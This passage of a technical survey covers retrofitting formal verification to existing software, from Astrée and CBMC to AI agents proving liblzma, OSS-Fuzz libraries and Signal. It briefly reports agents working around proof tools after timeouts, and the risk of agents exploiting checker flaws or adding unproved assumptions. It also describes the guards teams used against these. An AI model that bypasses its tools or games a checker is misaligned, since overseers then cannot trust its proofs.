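Before SDV could check a driver, Microsoft's experts had to write rules about the kernel. For run-time errors, such as overflow or division by zero, the C standard already supplies the rules. An analyser can therefore take existing source code, list every operation that might cause such an error, and try to prove that none ever does. In *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (2003), Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues chose this goal because it avoids the work of writing a formal specification. They were developing Astrée, the abstract interpretation tool that Airbus has used on flight-control software since 2004.

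### Ranges in a control loop

Control programs repeat one loop for as long as the machine runs. On each pass they read the sensors, compute an output and wait for the next clock tick. Here is a very small one:

```
x = 0
loop forever:
    s = read_sensor()              always between -5 and 5
    x = 0.9 * x + s
    output(1000 / (x + 200))
    wait for the next clock tick
```

The division fails if `x` ever equals −200. An engineer supplies the sensor's range, and the analyser has to work out the range of `x`. After one pass, `x` lies between −5 and 5. After two passes the limits are ±9.5, and after three they are ±13.55. The limits keep growing towards ±50 without reaching it, so an analyser that followed the loop pass by pass would never finish.

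Abstract interpretation therefore deliberately overestimates the range, a step called widening. The simplest kind of widening expands the range to "any number". That includes −200, so the analyser would report a division by zero that cannot happen. Astrée instead tries a list of thresholds in turn, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. When it reaches the range from −100 to 100, one more pass gives at most 0.9 × 100 + 5 = 95, which is still inside, so the range is a loop invariant. Since `x + 200` then lies between 100 and 300, the division is safe. Any threshold of at least 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 would have given a stable range, so the exact list rarely matters.

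False alarms also arise when the analyser does not track how values are related. Suppose `x` lies between 0 and 1 and the program computes `x - 0.2 * x`. Range analysis puts the second term between 0 and 0.2 and subtracts it as if it were independent of the first, which gives a range of −0.2 to 1 instead of the correct 0 to 0.8. If the program then divides by the result plus 0.1, the analyser reports another division by zero that cannot happen. Blanchet and colleagues removed such alarms by having Astrée simplify the expression to `0.8 * x` before computing its range.

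Digital filters, which smooth sensor readings, were harder. A typical filter computes each value from the previous two, `x` and `y`, and a new input `t`:

```
new = 1.5 * x - 0.7 * y + t
y = x
x = new
```

If `x` and `y` both lie between −M and M, range analysis allows the new value to be as large as 2.2M plus the input. The computed range more than doubles on every pass, although the real values stay small. Blanchet and colleagues worked out by hand what keeps them small. For a filter with coefficients a and b, and inputs no larger than T, each pass preserves this invariant:

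```
x² - a·x·y + b·y² <= k

provided that 0 < b < 1,  a² < 4b  and  k >= (T / (1 - √b))²
```

The points that satisfy it form an ellipse. With the coefficients above and T = 1, k is about 37.5, and `x` never exceeds about 14. Astrée's developers built this invariant into the tool, with an allowance for rounding errors, and Astrée now finds the right ellipse for each filter automatically.

### Removing the alarms from Airbus code

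The Astrée team refined their analyser on a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could assume that any alarms the analyser raised were false. The improvements cut the number of false alarms from 1,200 to 11 on their main test program, which had 132,000 lines of C and about 10,000 global variables. In November 2003, according to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, the tool proved that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, also 132,000 lines, has no run-time errors. The analysis took 1 hour 20 minutes on a PC. Airbus applied Astrée to the A380's flight-control code at the end of 2004, a few months before the aircraft first flew.

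Even the last few alarms are worth removing. Blanchet and colleagues estimated that, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, checking the alarms for a few hundred thousand lines by hand would take several person-years. An alarm can also hide other errors. In *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, Souyris and Delmas give the example of a program that computes `1 / x` on two successive lines. If `x` can be zero, Astrée warns only about the first line, because it assumes that dividing by zero stops the program.

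The same two Airbus engineers describe how they dealt with the alarms on a control program of about 200,000 lines (Delmas and Souyris, in *Astrée*). Each analysis took about six hours, and the first produced 467 alarms. Many came from a single routine, where Astrée was widening the ranges too often. The engineers could not fix this, so they extracted a short example and sent it to Astrée's developers. The developers added an option to widen less often, which reduced the number of alarms to 327.

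Many of the remaining alarms came from a function that looks up values in a table and divides by the difference between neighbouring entries. Suppose the table is 10, 20, 30 and position `i` is 0 or 1. Range analysis finds that entry `i` is between 10 and 20 and that entry `i + 1` is between 20 and 30, so it cannot rule out a difference of 0, even though the difference is always 10. The engineers added a directive that makes Astrée analyse each value of `i` separately, and the number of alarms fell to 11.

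At least one of the 11 alarms was real. The program checked that two hardware readings were both at least 25, then read them again and divided by their sum. Both could have changed to 0 between the check and the second reading. Delmas and Souyris report that they eventually reduced the number of alarms to zero, without being experts in abstract interpretation.

This success depended on the kind of program. Tools had generated most of the code from diagrams, so the same few patterns recurred and one refinement could remove hundreds of alarms. Astrée does not handle recursion or programs that allocate memory while running. The engineers also had to rewrite or remove some assembly functions, give a range for every input and limit how long the program would run. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, stress that someone must justify all such assumptions, because the proof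 fails if a sensor reading can fall outside its stated range.

Concurrent programs are much harder to analyse. Researchers extended Astrée to handle an Airbus program of 1.6 million lines whose tasks run under a real-time operating system. After four years, their prototype could analyse the whole program but still produced many alarms, according to ANR's *INS*.

### PolarSSL and one pattern of use

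Astrée's developers tailored it to control programs, whereas Frama-C is a general platform for C that combines several kinds of analysis. The aircraft maker Dassault-Aviation used Frama-C on generated flight-control code, in units of about 50,000 lines. Moy and Ledinot report that abstract interpretation proved about 85% of the required conditions and an annotation-based verifier proved the rest.

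In 2013, Cuoq used Frama-C to analyse PolarSSL, an encryption library. Engineers can state the range of a sensor, but an attacker can send a library like this any input. Cuoq looked for undefined behaviour, and also used Frama-C to compute which inputs each cryptographic function's output depends on, then compared the results with what he expected. This comparison could reveal, for example, an encryption function that ignored part of its key, but it does not prove that the function encrypts correctly.

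By April 2014 the company TrustInSoft was offering a report with a guarantee of this kind and promoting it as an answer to Heartbleed, a bug that let attackers steal data from users of a rival library (TrustInSoft's *No More Heartbleed* (2014)). The guarantee rules out buffer overflows, division by zero, use of freed memory, uninitialised variables and several other weaknesses, but only for people who compile, configure and use PolarSSL as the report describes (TrustInSoft's *PolarSSL Verification Kit* (2020)). An application that switches on a different feature or calls the library differently may run code that nobody has analysed.

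A bug from the same period shows why the pattern of use can matter. While reading a certificate, PolarSSL could try to free memory through a pointer it had never set. According to Mbed TLS's *PolarSSL Security Advisory 2014-04* (2014), this affected clients, but it affected servers only if they asked clients for certificates. A correct proof about a server that never asks for certificates would therefore not protect clients. The advisory doesn't mention the configuration that TrustInSoft verified, so it is not evidence against that proof.

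TrustInSoft's co-founder Benjamin Monate describes how to widen the pattern of use step by step. An engineer starts with an existing test, analyses only the path it takes, and fixes any errors. The engineer then replaces the test's fixed inputs with more general ones and repeats the process. In Google's image library libwebp, this kind of analysis exposed a comparison whose result depended on where the program's data lay in memory. Ordinary tests had missed it because they used memory layouts in which nothing went wrong. If the process stops before it covers every behaviour, the library has fewer bugs but no complete proof. Monate also says in *Applying formal methods to existing software* that nobody can reliably predict how long a complete proof will take, because that depends on how many bugs turn up. Cuoq's person-month is therefore a poor basis for estimating the effort another library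 would need.

### Amazon's proof harnesses

Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) used the bounded model checker CBMC instead. They first proved that the boot code already running in the company's data centres was memory safe, as *Model checking boot code from AWS data centers* (2018) reports. They then turned to AWS C Common, a library of basic data structures on which many of Amazon's other C libraries depend. For each function they wrote a harness. The following is a simplified version of an example from Chong, Cook and colleagues (2020), in *Code-Level Model Checking in the Software Development Workflow*, for a function that looks up an entry in a list:

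```
list  = any list up to a fixed size
index = any number
assume that list is valid

call get(list, index)

if get succeeded:  check that list has data and that index < length
check that list is still valid
```

It looks like a unit test, so Amazon's developers could read it easily, but CBMC covers every list and index that the assumptions allow. CBMC also checks each memory access inside `get`. The engineers turned on CBMC's optional check that it had unrolled every loop enough times.

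Most of the specification is the definition of "valid". For this list it means, among other things, that the number of entries times the size of an entry doesn't overflow, and that the list has at least that much memory. The engineers began with a simple definition and refined it with the library's developers, who disagreed at first about whether an empty list must have a null pointer. They added the agreed conditions to the library as assertions, so that ordinary tests would check whether callers meet them. This exposed faulty tests in another of Amazon's libraries.

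One full-time engineer and two interns verified 171 functions in 24 weeks. The average harness had about 20 lines. They found and fixed 83 problems:

| Cause | Problems |
|---|---|
| Null pointers | 57 |
| Wrong behaviour | 11 |
| Integer overflow | 10 |
| Other memory errors | 5 |

They rated only two of the 83 as high severity and 50 as low. One of the overflows was in the code that creates a list. On a 32-bit machine, a list of 1,073,741,825 four-byte entries needs 4,294,967,300 bytes, but that number wraps around to 4, so the program would reserve room for a single entry. The proofs cover functions that account for 98% of the calls to C Common from Amazon's encryption toolkit. The other 2% use concurrency, which the tools could not handle. Amazon reruns the proofs whenever a developer proposes a change.

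### Repeating Amazon's proofs with other tools

Amazon published its harnesses, and Priya, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Verified Code*, spent a year repeating the work. They adapted 169 harnesses to SeaHorn, another bounded model checker, and 153 to KLEE, which follows a program's paths with symbols in place of concrete inputs. They found no new bugs in the library, which is good evidence that the original proofs had worked. But they did find mistakes in the specifications:

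- The definition of a valid byte buffer tested its length where it should have tested its capacity. It therefore accepted a buffer that claimed to have free space but had no memory at all. Other assumptions in the harnesses happened to exclude such buffers.
- One check applied only if a number was both less than b − 5 and at least b + 5. No execution could reach it, so CBMC never tested it, possibly for several years.
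- A stub that stood in for deleting an entry from a table did not reduce the count of entries, and this hid an error in another specification.

When Priya and colleagues reported the problems, Amazon reviewed its harnesses and fixed many similar problems. Its engineers had relied on code review and on measuring which lines each proof covered, but neither caught these mistakes. SeaHorn found the unreachable check because the researchers had added a test for whether every check can be reached, much like the test for contradictory preconditions.

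Priya and colleagues also removed some of the size limits. To check the function that returns the first entry of a linked list, Amazon's harness built whole lists up to a maximum length. Their harness builds only the first entry and lets its link point to an arbitrary address, so following the link would cause a memory error. The proof succeeds, so the function never follows the link and the result holds for lists of any length. This works only for functions that access a few entries near the ends of a list.

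### Rust's standard library

Rust's compiler rejects most code that could misuse memory, but it can't fully check code that programmers mark as `unsafe`, such as code that works directly with raw pointers. Rust's standard library has about 7,500 unsafe functions, and about 3,000 safe ones that contain unsafe code. In November 2024 a campaign began to prove that the library has no undefined behaviour. In *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, Cook, Delmas and colleagues (2026) say they believe it is the largest verification campaign reported for a software library.

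The Rust Foundation runs the effort to verify the Rust standard library as a contest with cash prizes, and had published 29 challenges by March 2026. *Lessons Learned So Far From a Community Effort to Verify the Rust Standard Library* (2025) reports nine completed challenges, six of them completed with Kani, a tool for Rust that uses CBMC.

Contributors wrote 725 Kani harnesses by hand in the first 16 months, but the number of contracts levelled off around October 2025. Cook and colleagues therefore built Autoharness, which generates a harness that calls a function with arbitrary values of the right types. They ran it on all 33,955 functions in the library:

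| Result | Functions |
|---|---|
| Verified: safe functions without unsafe code of their own | 10,194 |
| Verified: safe functions that contain unsafe code | 970 |
| Verified: unsafe functions | 806 |
| Proof failed | 4,778 |
| Skipped | 17,207 |

The 11,970 verified functions make up 35% of the library, but most of them are not unsafe functions, which were the main concern. Autoharness verified only 806 of the unsafe functions, about 11%. Of these, 622 passed without a contract, and Cook and colleagues treat them only as candidates for human review. Such a function may be harmless, or may be unsafe in a way Kani doesn't check, such as breaking Rust's rules about when two pointers may refer to the same memory. The strongest results are for the 989 functions that Kani verified against contracts, 694 of them with handwritten harnesses.

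A failed proof does not always mean the code has a bug. Rust's Duration type, for example, stores nanoseconds in a field that must stay below one billion, but an automatic harness also includes larger values unless someone has specified this limit. Many other proofs failed because Kani had no model of a built-in operation. More than half of the skipped functions were generic, meaning they work with many types, and Autoharness cannot yet choose types for them.

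Some contributors used VeriFast, an annotation-based verifier, to verify 19 functions of the library's linked list for lists of any length. They had to change the code slightly, for instance by replacing `for` loops, but a second check proves that the changed version can do everything the original can. Neither of the two concurrency challenges has an accepted solution yet.

The campaign has found no new memory-safety bugs, though it has exposed incorrect safety comments and missing `unsafe` markings. Cook and colleagues attribute the lack of new bugs to the library's existing tests. Amazon's team found 83 problems in a much smaller C library, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the language and how much to earlier testing.

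### When freedom from crashes is enough

Harnesses limit the size of data structures so that the solver can finish, which means they can miss faults that need a large data structure. Java's TimSort, for example, crashed on an array of 67,108,864 entries, which is larger than any practical harness would build. The limit matters little for faults that need only a large number, since CBMC checks every possible value anyway. Astrée has no such limit, because widening covers any number of passes through a loop, but it produces false alarms that someone has to remove.

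Neither method shows that the code computes the right results. A version of `get` that rejected invalid indexes but returned the first entry for every valid one would pass every check in Amazon's harness. Astrée would accept a flight-control program that moved a rudder the wrong way. Souyris and Delmas write that proving a program free of run-time errors is "obviously not a proof that this program is safe".

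Proving the absence of run-time errors is therefore most valuable where such an error would do far more damage than a wrong answer, or where tests would easily reveal a wrong answer. Encryption libraries meet both conditions fairly well. A memory error can expose secrets to anyone who can send the program a message, while a library that encrypted incorrectly would soon fail to communicate with other software. The proof is also a sensible first step toward proving more. Monate places this guarantee third on a five-level scale topped by full functional correctness, which he says developers attempt only for very specific parts of critical software.

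Ruling out run-time errors is not enough for a flight-control program, because wrong output can crash the aircraft. Airbus still tests how its software behaves, and for parts of the A380, A350 and A400M software it has replaced unit tests with proofs of functional correctness. It designs those parts to be proved. As Moy and Ledinot describe the process, engineers write each function's contract during detailed design, before anyone writes the code.

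## Having AI agents write the proofs for existing code

In the retrofits described so far, people had to write whatever an automatic tool could not find, and on large systems they ran out of time. After seven months, 14 engineers had verified about a fifth of Hyper-V. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that language models are unusually well suited to this work because it does no harm if they make things up. The proof checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model has to try again. He expected proofs to become much cheaper and writing specifications to become the hard part.

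Over the following year, AI agents wrote large proofs about a compression library, 123 libraries that Google tests for crashes, and the encryption code of the messaging app Signal. Each team obtained its specifications in a different way.

### liblzma: people, agents and Rocq

liblzma is the library behind xz-utils, a widely used set of compression tools. Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, had agents prove that the central parts of its decoder use memory safely. The agents ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. They wrote their proofs in the Verified Software Toolchain (VST), a framework for reasoning about C in Rocq. The team had first considered other programs, including the database SQLite, but these were too large or used parts of C that VST does not support. liblzma is therefore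 a fairly favourable example of old C code.

The decoder is still hard to verify. Compressed data includes instructions to go back some distance in the recent output and copy a number of bytes from there. If the output so far is `ab`, the instruction "go back 2 and copy 6" gives `abababab`, so the copy reads bytes it has just written. The recent output sits in a circular buffer, so the read and write positions can also wrap around to the start. And the decoder can run out of input at almost any point, return to its caller and later resume in the middle of a symbol.

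For each function, people wrote a model and a contract. The model is a small program in Rocq that computes what the function should return and how it should change the decoder's state. The contract specifies which memory the function may use and requires the C code to match the model. Agents then wrote the proof, and Rocq checked it. The proving agents could not change a model or a contract. If an agent thought one was wrong, it had to stop, explain why and propose a correction for a person to approve.

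Before starting the proofs, the team compared the model with the real program. A debugger recorded the relevant memory at the start and end of each call to the main decoding function, `lzma_decode`, and the team ran the model on the same inputs. Comparing only the decompressed files could have missed mistakes, because a wrong intermediate state may cause an error only in a later call. The comparison led to six corrections.

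The proofs were too large for a single agent. Checking one file could take hours and 20 GB of memory, and an agent usually managed a few hundred proof steps before it filled its context window, the amount of text a language model can work with at once. The team therefore built a tool that moves one unproved goal from a proof into a separate file. A coordinating agent assigned each file to a proving agent, which could edit only that file and left notes for the next agent. The work on `lzma_decode` took 1,595 sessions over 70 days.

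The agents did not always follow the procedure. When a proof step timed out, some treated it as a fault in the tools and tried to work around them, although the problem was in the step itself. The team added scripts that blocked the slower way of checking a file and reminded the agents what a timeout meant.

In June 2026, for example, an agent was stuck on the function that reads the header of each chunk of data, which may be compressed or uncompressed. The loop invariant allowed a state in which the program had just recorded the size of a compressed chunk but would next copy an uncompressed one. In that state, the goal the agent had to prove was false. The agent worked out that the C code can never reach this state, because only a compressed chunk's header sets that size, and such a header never leads to the copying step. It proposed a stronger invariant, a person accepted it, and agents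 then proved it at the nine places in the code that have to establish it.

If the new invariant had been false, the proof would have failed at one of those places. But an overly strong precondition can hide a bug without making any proof fail, which is a good reason not to let agents write or change contracts.

### Rewriting liblzma for the proof

VST does not support `goto`, copying a whole structure in one assignment, or `switch` statements that jump into the middle of a loop. seL4's programmers decided in advance to avoid some of these features, but liblzma's programmers had used them freely. The main loop of `lzma_decode` was built around such a `switch`, so the team had to rewrite the loop's control flow before any agent could start on the proof.

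Removing `goto` had a large side effect. The original function jumped to one shared block of code whenever it had to stop early, and the new version repeats that block each time:

```
original:                          rewritten:

if no input is left:               if no input is left:
    goto out                           save the decoder's state
...                                    return
if no input is left:               ...
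    goto out                       if no input is left:
...                                    save the decoder's state
out:                                   return
    save the decoder's state
    return
```

The rewritten function has 338 lines of C, or 1,934 once its abbreviations are expanded. The block appears 32 times in the expanded code and makes up about 65% of the compiled function. For each copy, the agents had to prove that stopping there leaves the decoder in a valid state.

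This largely explains why the proof of `lzma_decode` has 183,268 lines, or 542 for each line of C. The function that reads chunk headers has 98 lines of C and needed only 5,643 lines of proof. But when Shlyakhtun and colleagues counted basic statements after expansion, the main proofs of both functions had about 38 lines per statement. The agents also repeated themselves: about 42% of the lines in the 28 separate proof files are in blocks that appear word for word in more than one file, and one argument appears 63 times.

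The proof attempt exposed one fault. A program may call one form of the decoder with no new input and a null pointer, in which case the code adds zero to the null pointer and later subtracts one null pointer from another. The C standard leaves both operations undefined. On ordinary processors both give zero, so the fault has probably done little damage. The contract for `lzma_decode` excludes this call, so the theorem does not cover it.

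In another place, liblzma's programmers had noted in a comment that their pointer arithmetic violates the C standard. The team left that code unchanged because VST uses the CompCert compiler's definition of C, which allows a program to compute such an address as long as it doesn't use it. The theorem therefore applies to C as CompCert defines it, which is slightly more permissive than the standard.

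The agents completed proofs for 27 functions, 22 in the decoder and five that support it, for example by allocating memory. Each proof shows that the function never makes an invalid memory access and that, if it returns, its result agrees with the model. The proofs don't show that the functions always return. The team assumed that the basic routines for allocating and freeing memory work. It left out the code that parses `.xz` files and checks their integrity, and all the code for compressing data.

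The theorems are also about the rewritten source, and nobody has proved that it behaves like the original, which is what people use. Contributors to the campaign on Rust's standard library used a second check to show that their rewritten linked list behaves like the original.

Shlyakhtun and colleagues have no record of how many hours people spent on reviews, and nobody has done the same proof without agents. The amount of human work the agents saved is therefore unknown, although few teams would have written 183,268 lines of proof about one function by hand.

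### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

The liblzma team had to write a model and a contract for each function. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project that started from something many libraries already have. The company worked with Theorem, a formal-methods firm, on libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continually runs open-source software on random inputs to make it crash. To take part, a library needs at least one entry point, a short function that accepts any sequence of bytes and passes it to the library. For a library that reads structured text, it might look like this:

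```
test(data, size):
    tree = parse(data, size)
    if tree is not null:
        print(tree)
        free(tree)
```

A fuzzer can try billions of inputs, but there are more than 10²⁴⁰ different files of just 100 bytes. The project turned each entry point into a statement about all of them:

```
for every input smaller than 64 MB:
    the program that runs test on this input exits normally,
    without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion
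```

Claude then had to prove the statement in Rocq. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude succeeded for 239 entry points in 123 libraries.

This approach avoids most of the work of writing specifications. "Exits normally" means the same thing for every library, and the entry point already determines how the test uses the code, much as one of Amazon's harnesses does. The size limit is much higher than Amazon's because a proof in Rocq doesn't have to unroll loops, but the array that crashed Java's TimSort would still exceed it.

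The proofs are very long. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports a total that works out at about 750,000 lines for each entry point. That is more than seL4's proofs and specifications combined in 2014, although seL4's proofs established much stronger properties. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a proof of about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or roughly 33 lines per instruction. The proofs are long partly because they have to cover everything in the compiled program, including its start-up code and the parts of the C library it uses.

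According to OpenNET, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Fuzzing can miss a bug if no random input reaches it, whereas a proof has to cover every branch that any input could take. These libraries had already been through automated testing, so the number of new bugs is good evidence that attempting a proof can expose bugs that testing misses.

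Like other safety proofs, the theorems don't show that the library's results are correct, and they cover only the ways the entry point uses it. They can show more if the entry point contains assertions. For example, if it compresses data, decompresses the result and asserts that the data is unchanged, then proving that the assertion never fails also proves that compression loses no data.

### From crashes to correct results

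Two other parts of the project addressed more than crashes. In one, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code, which handles compressed data, conforms to RFC 1950, the published description of the format. This proved the functional correctness of existing code, which was possible because a precise description already existed.

Python has no such description. Claude wrote a new interpreter for part of the language in Rust and used Verus to prove that it follows a formal account of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. The team then ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both interpreters. OpenNET reports that the results agreed for 99.95% of them and that the differences in the rest, roughly 850 programs, were known special cases. Only these tests, not the proof, check whether the formal account matches CPython.

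In a separate project, described in *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 translate CPython functions into Lean line by line. Agents compared each translation with the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it, and a function counted only after a second agent had checked the work. By November 9, 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16% of CPython. The work produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of which describe ways ordinary Python code can crash the interpreter or corrupt memory.

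The theorems in this project are about the Lean copies. If a copy differs from the C code on an input that nobody tested, a theorem can be true of the copy and false of CPython. This matters a great deal to someone who wants a guarantee, but little for finding bugs, because anyone can run the real program to see whether a suspected bug occurs.

### Signal's security guarantees

Most OSS-Fuzz libraries have no specification beyond not crashing, but cryptographers have long stated precisely what a secure messaging protocol should achieve. Google DeepMind used such statements as specifications for libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal protocol. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs about libsignal's unmodified code, compiled for 64-bit Arm processors.

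A messaging program like Signal replaces its keys all the time. In the simplest scheme, it computes the key for the next message by running the current key through a hash function, which nobody can practically reverse, and then deletes the current key. Someone who steals the current key therefore cannot use it to read earlier messages, a property called forward secrecy. The thief could still compute every later key, so the two phones also regularly mix in fresh random secrets. After that, the stolen key is useless for new messages, which is called post-compromise security. The agents proved that the libsignal code has both properties. They also proved that it authenticates the people communicating and that the key they agree on at first contact remains secret.

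A coding mistake can break such guarantees even if the design is sound, for instance if a program keeps using an old key. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe their proofs as the first to connect such security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

They used two kinds of proof that are common in cryptography. Symbolic proofs assume encryption is perfect, so an attacker without the key learns nothing from an encrypted message. Computational proofs are more realistic because they allow the attacker to run any practical algorithm and put a limit on the attacker's chance of success.

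An agent guided by people translated Signal's security goals into Lean. Other agents worked on the proofs by themselves, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification. The result was about 6.5 million lines of Lean. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and the description of what each machine instruction does. This is 0.4% of the total, but three times as long as seL4's C code.

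*Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes DeepMind's account of how people checked this material. Experts reviewed every specification. Agents then went through the finished development and marked about 1% of it for a person to review again. Letting agents choose what people review is risky because a model that misunderstood a definition might also fail to mark it. The experts' review reduces this risk.

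The researchers also tested whether their specifications were strong enough. According to a WIRED report that Schneier quotes, they ran AlphaProof Code on versions of Signal with known vulnerabilities that its developers had fixed long ago. The system identified the vulnerabilities and showed that those versions could not be verified. The test provides less evidence about kinds of vulnerability that nobody has yet found in Signal.

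The project took four weeks and found no new flaws in the parts of the code it examined. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the proofs concern a test program for two-person conversations, which contains only part of libsignal. VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) lists group chats, the Android and iPhone apps, key generation and side-channel attacks among the things left out. WhatsApp uses the same protocol, but the proofs do not cover its software. The proofs also do not help someone whose phone an attacker controls, because the attacker can read messages before the phone encrypts them.

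### Machine code and source code

Anthropic and DeepMind both chose to prove theorems about compiled programs, whereas the liblzma team worked with C. For old code, working on the compiled program removes several obstacles:

- The compiler has already translated `goto`, unusual `switch` statements and every other awkward feature into simple instructions and jumps. Nobody has to rewrite the source first.
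- The same method works for C, for Rust and for handwritten assembler, which most of the kernel projects had to treat separately or leave out.
- The proof does not depend on the compiler being correct.
- A machine instruction has a defined effect in most cases where C leaves the result undefined. On a RISC-V processor, for example, the overflow in binary search always gives a negative number, and the proof fails where the program uses it to read the array.

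A theorem about one binary gives no guarantee to people who compile the source themselves. For example, liblzma adds zero to a null pointer, which is harmless in one compiled program, but the C standard allows another compiler to turn the same line into something else. Changing a single line or updating the compiler also produces different instructions, and then someone has to repair the proof.

Machine code also lacks much of what makes source code understandable. It has no types, few names, and backward jumps instead of loops. All the program's data share one memory, so a proof has to show repeatedly that changing one value leaves the others alone. People would find most of this work unbearably tedious, but agents can do it, which is probably why verifying machine code became practical only when agents took over the proofs.

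Anthropic's proofs also assume a RISC-V processor and musl, a small C library, but most people run the libraries they cover on x86 or Arm processors with a larger C library called glibc. The security company Zellic is working on that harder case with a partner, V12. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a model of x86 programs in Lean and a proof that covers one complete program, from when Linux starts it until it exits. Zellic and V12 began the project in mid-September 2026 and published this result on October 30.

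Leip gives some idea of how much harder x86 is. On x86 with glibc, a simple program runs about ten times as many different instructions before it reaches the programmer's own code as it does on RISC-V with musl. One function it calls on the way, which compares two strings, has 14 instructions in musl's RISC-V version. The version that glibc selected for Zellic's processor has 316, with 45 jumps.

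The theorem allows the program to crash during start-up, but if it gets past that point, it must end in the specified way. The proof also assumes that the processor is the same model as in the team's test machine, that requests to Linux for memory never fail, and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. It covers only single-threaded programs. Anthropic's proofs don't cover multiple threads either, nor do they cover faulty hardware or dynamic linking, in which a program loads its libraries when it starts.

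Proofs about binaries might also have some value against attacks on the build process. In 2024 someone hid a backdoor in xz-utils through its release and build process, so a proof about liblzma's ordinary source code would have missed it. A proof about the published binary would have concerned the code that contained the backdoor, but a theorem that the program never crashes could still have been true, because a backdoor does not have to cause a crash.

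*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes another approach, in which existing tools translate cryptographic Rust code into Lean. Two AI provers, Aristotle and Aleph, then prove that the translation matches mathematical definitions from a specification library. These proofs are about something much closer to what the programmers wrote, and nobody has to copy the code by hand, but they depend on the translation tools and the Rust compiler.

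### Where the specifications came from

| Project | What the theorems describe | Property | Lines of proof | Source of the specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| liblzma | rewritten C source of 27 functions | memory safety and agreement with a model | about 260,000 | people wrote it and tested the model |
| Anthropic and Theorem | RISC-V programs for 239 entry points | normal exit on inputs below 64 MB | about 180 million | existing fuzz tests, converted automatically |
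| AlphaProof Code | one Arm program that uses libsignal | four kinds of security guarantee | about 6.5 million | agents and people wrote it, and experts reviewed it |

The figure for liblzma leaves out about 776,000 lines in which a tool restated the goals that agents had to prove.

The project with the most lines of proof has the simplest specification, because a team can apply a property to 123 libraries without studying each one only if the property means the same for every library. The other two projects proved more about less code, and people had to decide what that code was supposed to do.

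Agents can help with that decision, as they did for Signal, but a proof checker can't check whether they got it right. The liblzma team used recorded executions to find mistakes in its model, and DeepMind's researchers used the old vulnerabilities to find specifications that were too weak. Fuzz tests have the advantage that people wrote them for another purpose and have run them many times, so someone would probably have noticed an entry point that never reached the library.

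### Objections to the new proofs

In September 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, wrote that he had asked Claude to formalise one of Anthropic's own software packages, and that a couple of short prompts had led to 16 sets of bug fixes. The best-argued criticism came from Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) accept that the bugs were real and call the result good news, but they think such a run "doesn't yet answer" whether the code is correct. If the same model writes the description of the program, the specification and the proof, it may have proved something irrelevant about a program that nobody uses.

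Tolmach and Klaus wrote this before Anthropic's report on the 123 libraries and before AlphaProof Code. Their point about the description of the program applies less to these projects, which worked from the compiled code. A mistake about what an instruction does could still invalidate a proof, but a team has to describe each processor only once, and every later proof on that processor reuses the description. Their point about specifications still applies. DeepMind addressed it for Signal with human review. The fuzz tests address it with a property simple enough for anyone to understand, but that simplicity also means the property leaves out most of what the libraries are for.

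A more common objection is that nobody can read the proofs. A commenter on Schneier's blog asked who was going to get through six million lines of Lean. Langley (2026) had already given the usual reply in July, in *We have proof automation now*, that once the statement is right, it hardly matters what the proof contains, because the checker has confirmed that it is valid. Leip says the same about Zellic's proofs. People need to read the statement, the description of the machine and the assumptions, which for Signal total 26,000 lines instead of 6.5 million.

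This reply depends on the checker. In May 2026 Klaus and colleagues wrote that AI output "cannot compromise soundness" because Lean's kernel checks every proof. In July Lean's developers repaired a flaw in that kernel. Nothing suggests that any agent in these projects exploited such a flaw, but an agent that keeps trying until the checker accepts something is more likely to stumble on one than a person who wants to understand why a theorem is true. Running the finished proofs through a second, separately written checker would be a sensible precaution, and checkers such as con-leche now make this easier for Lean.

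Agents can also get a proof accepted by adding an unproved assumption to it. The liblzma team guarded against this by having Rocq list everything that each finished proof assumes. The only assumptions listed were the standard ones that come with VST and the ones about allocating and freeing memory.

Langley names two exceptions to the rule that the contents of a proof don't matter. Some proofs use too much memory for the checker, and proofs have to change when the code does. The liblzma project ran into the first problem, and after finishing the proofs, the team had agents work on making them faster to check. Most of the files the agents revised took at least 30% less time to check.

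There is less evidence on the second problem. In June, agents updated the liblzma proofs at nine places on the same day that a person approved the stronger invariant, which suggests that they can handle small changes quickly. But that change was to the specification, and the team that had built the tools made it during development. A proof that repeats one argument 63 times would be very tedious for a person to maintain, so projects that adopt these proofs will probably depend on agents to keep them up to date. These libraries change often, and most of the proofs are only weeks old, so nobody yet knows how well that will work.

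## Isolating, replacing or translating the old code

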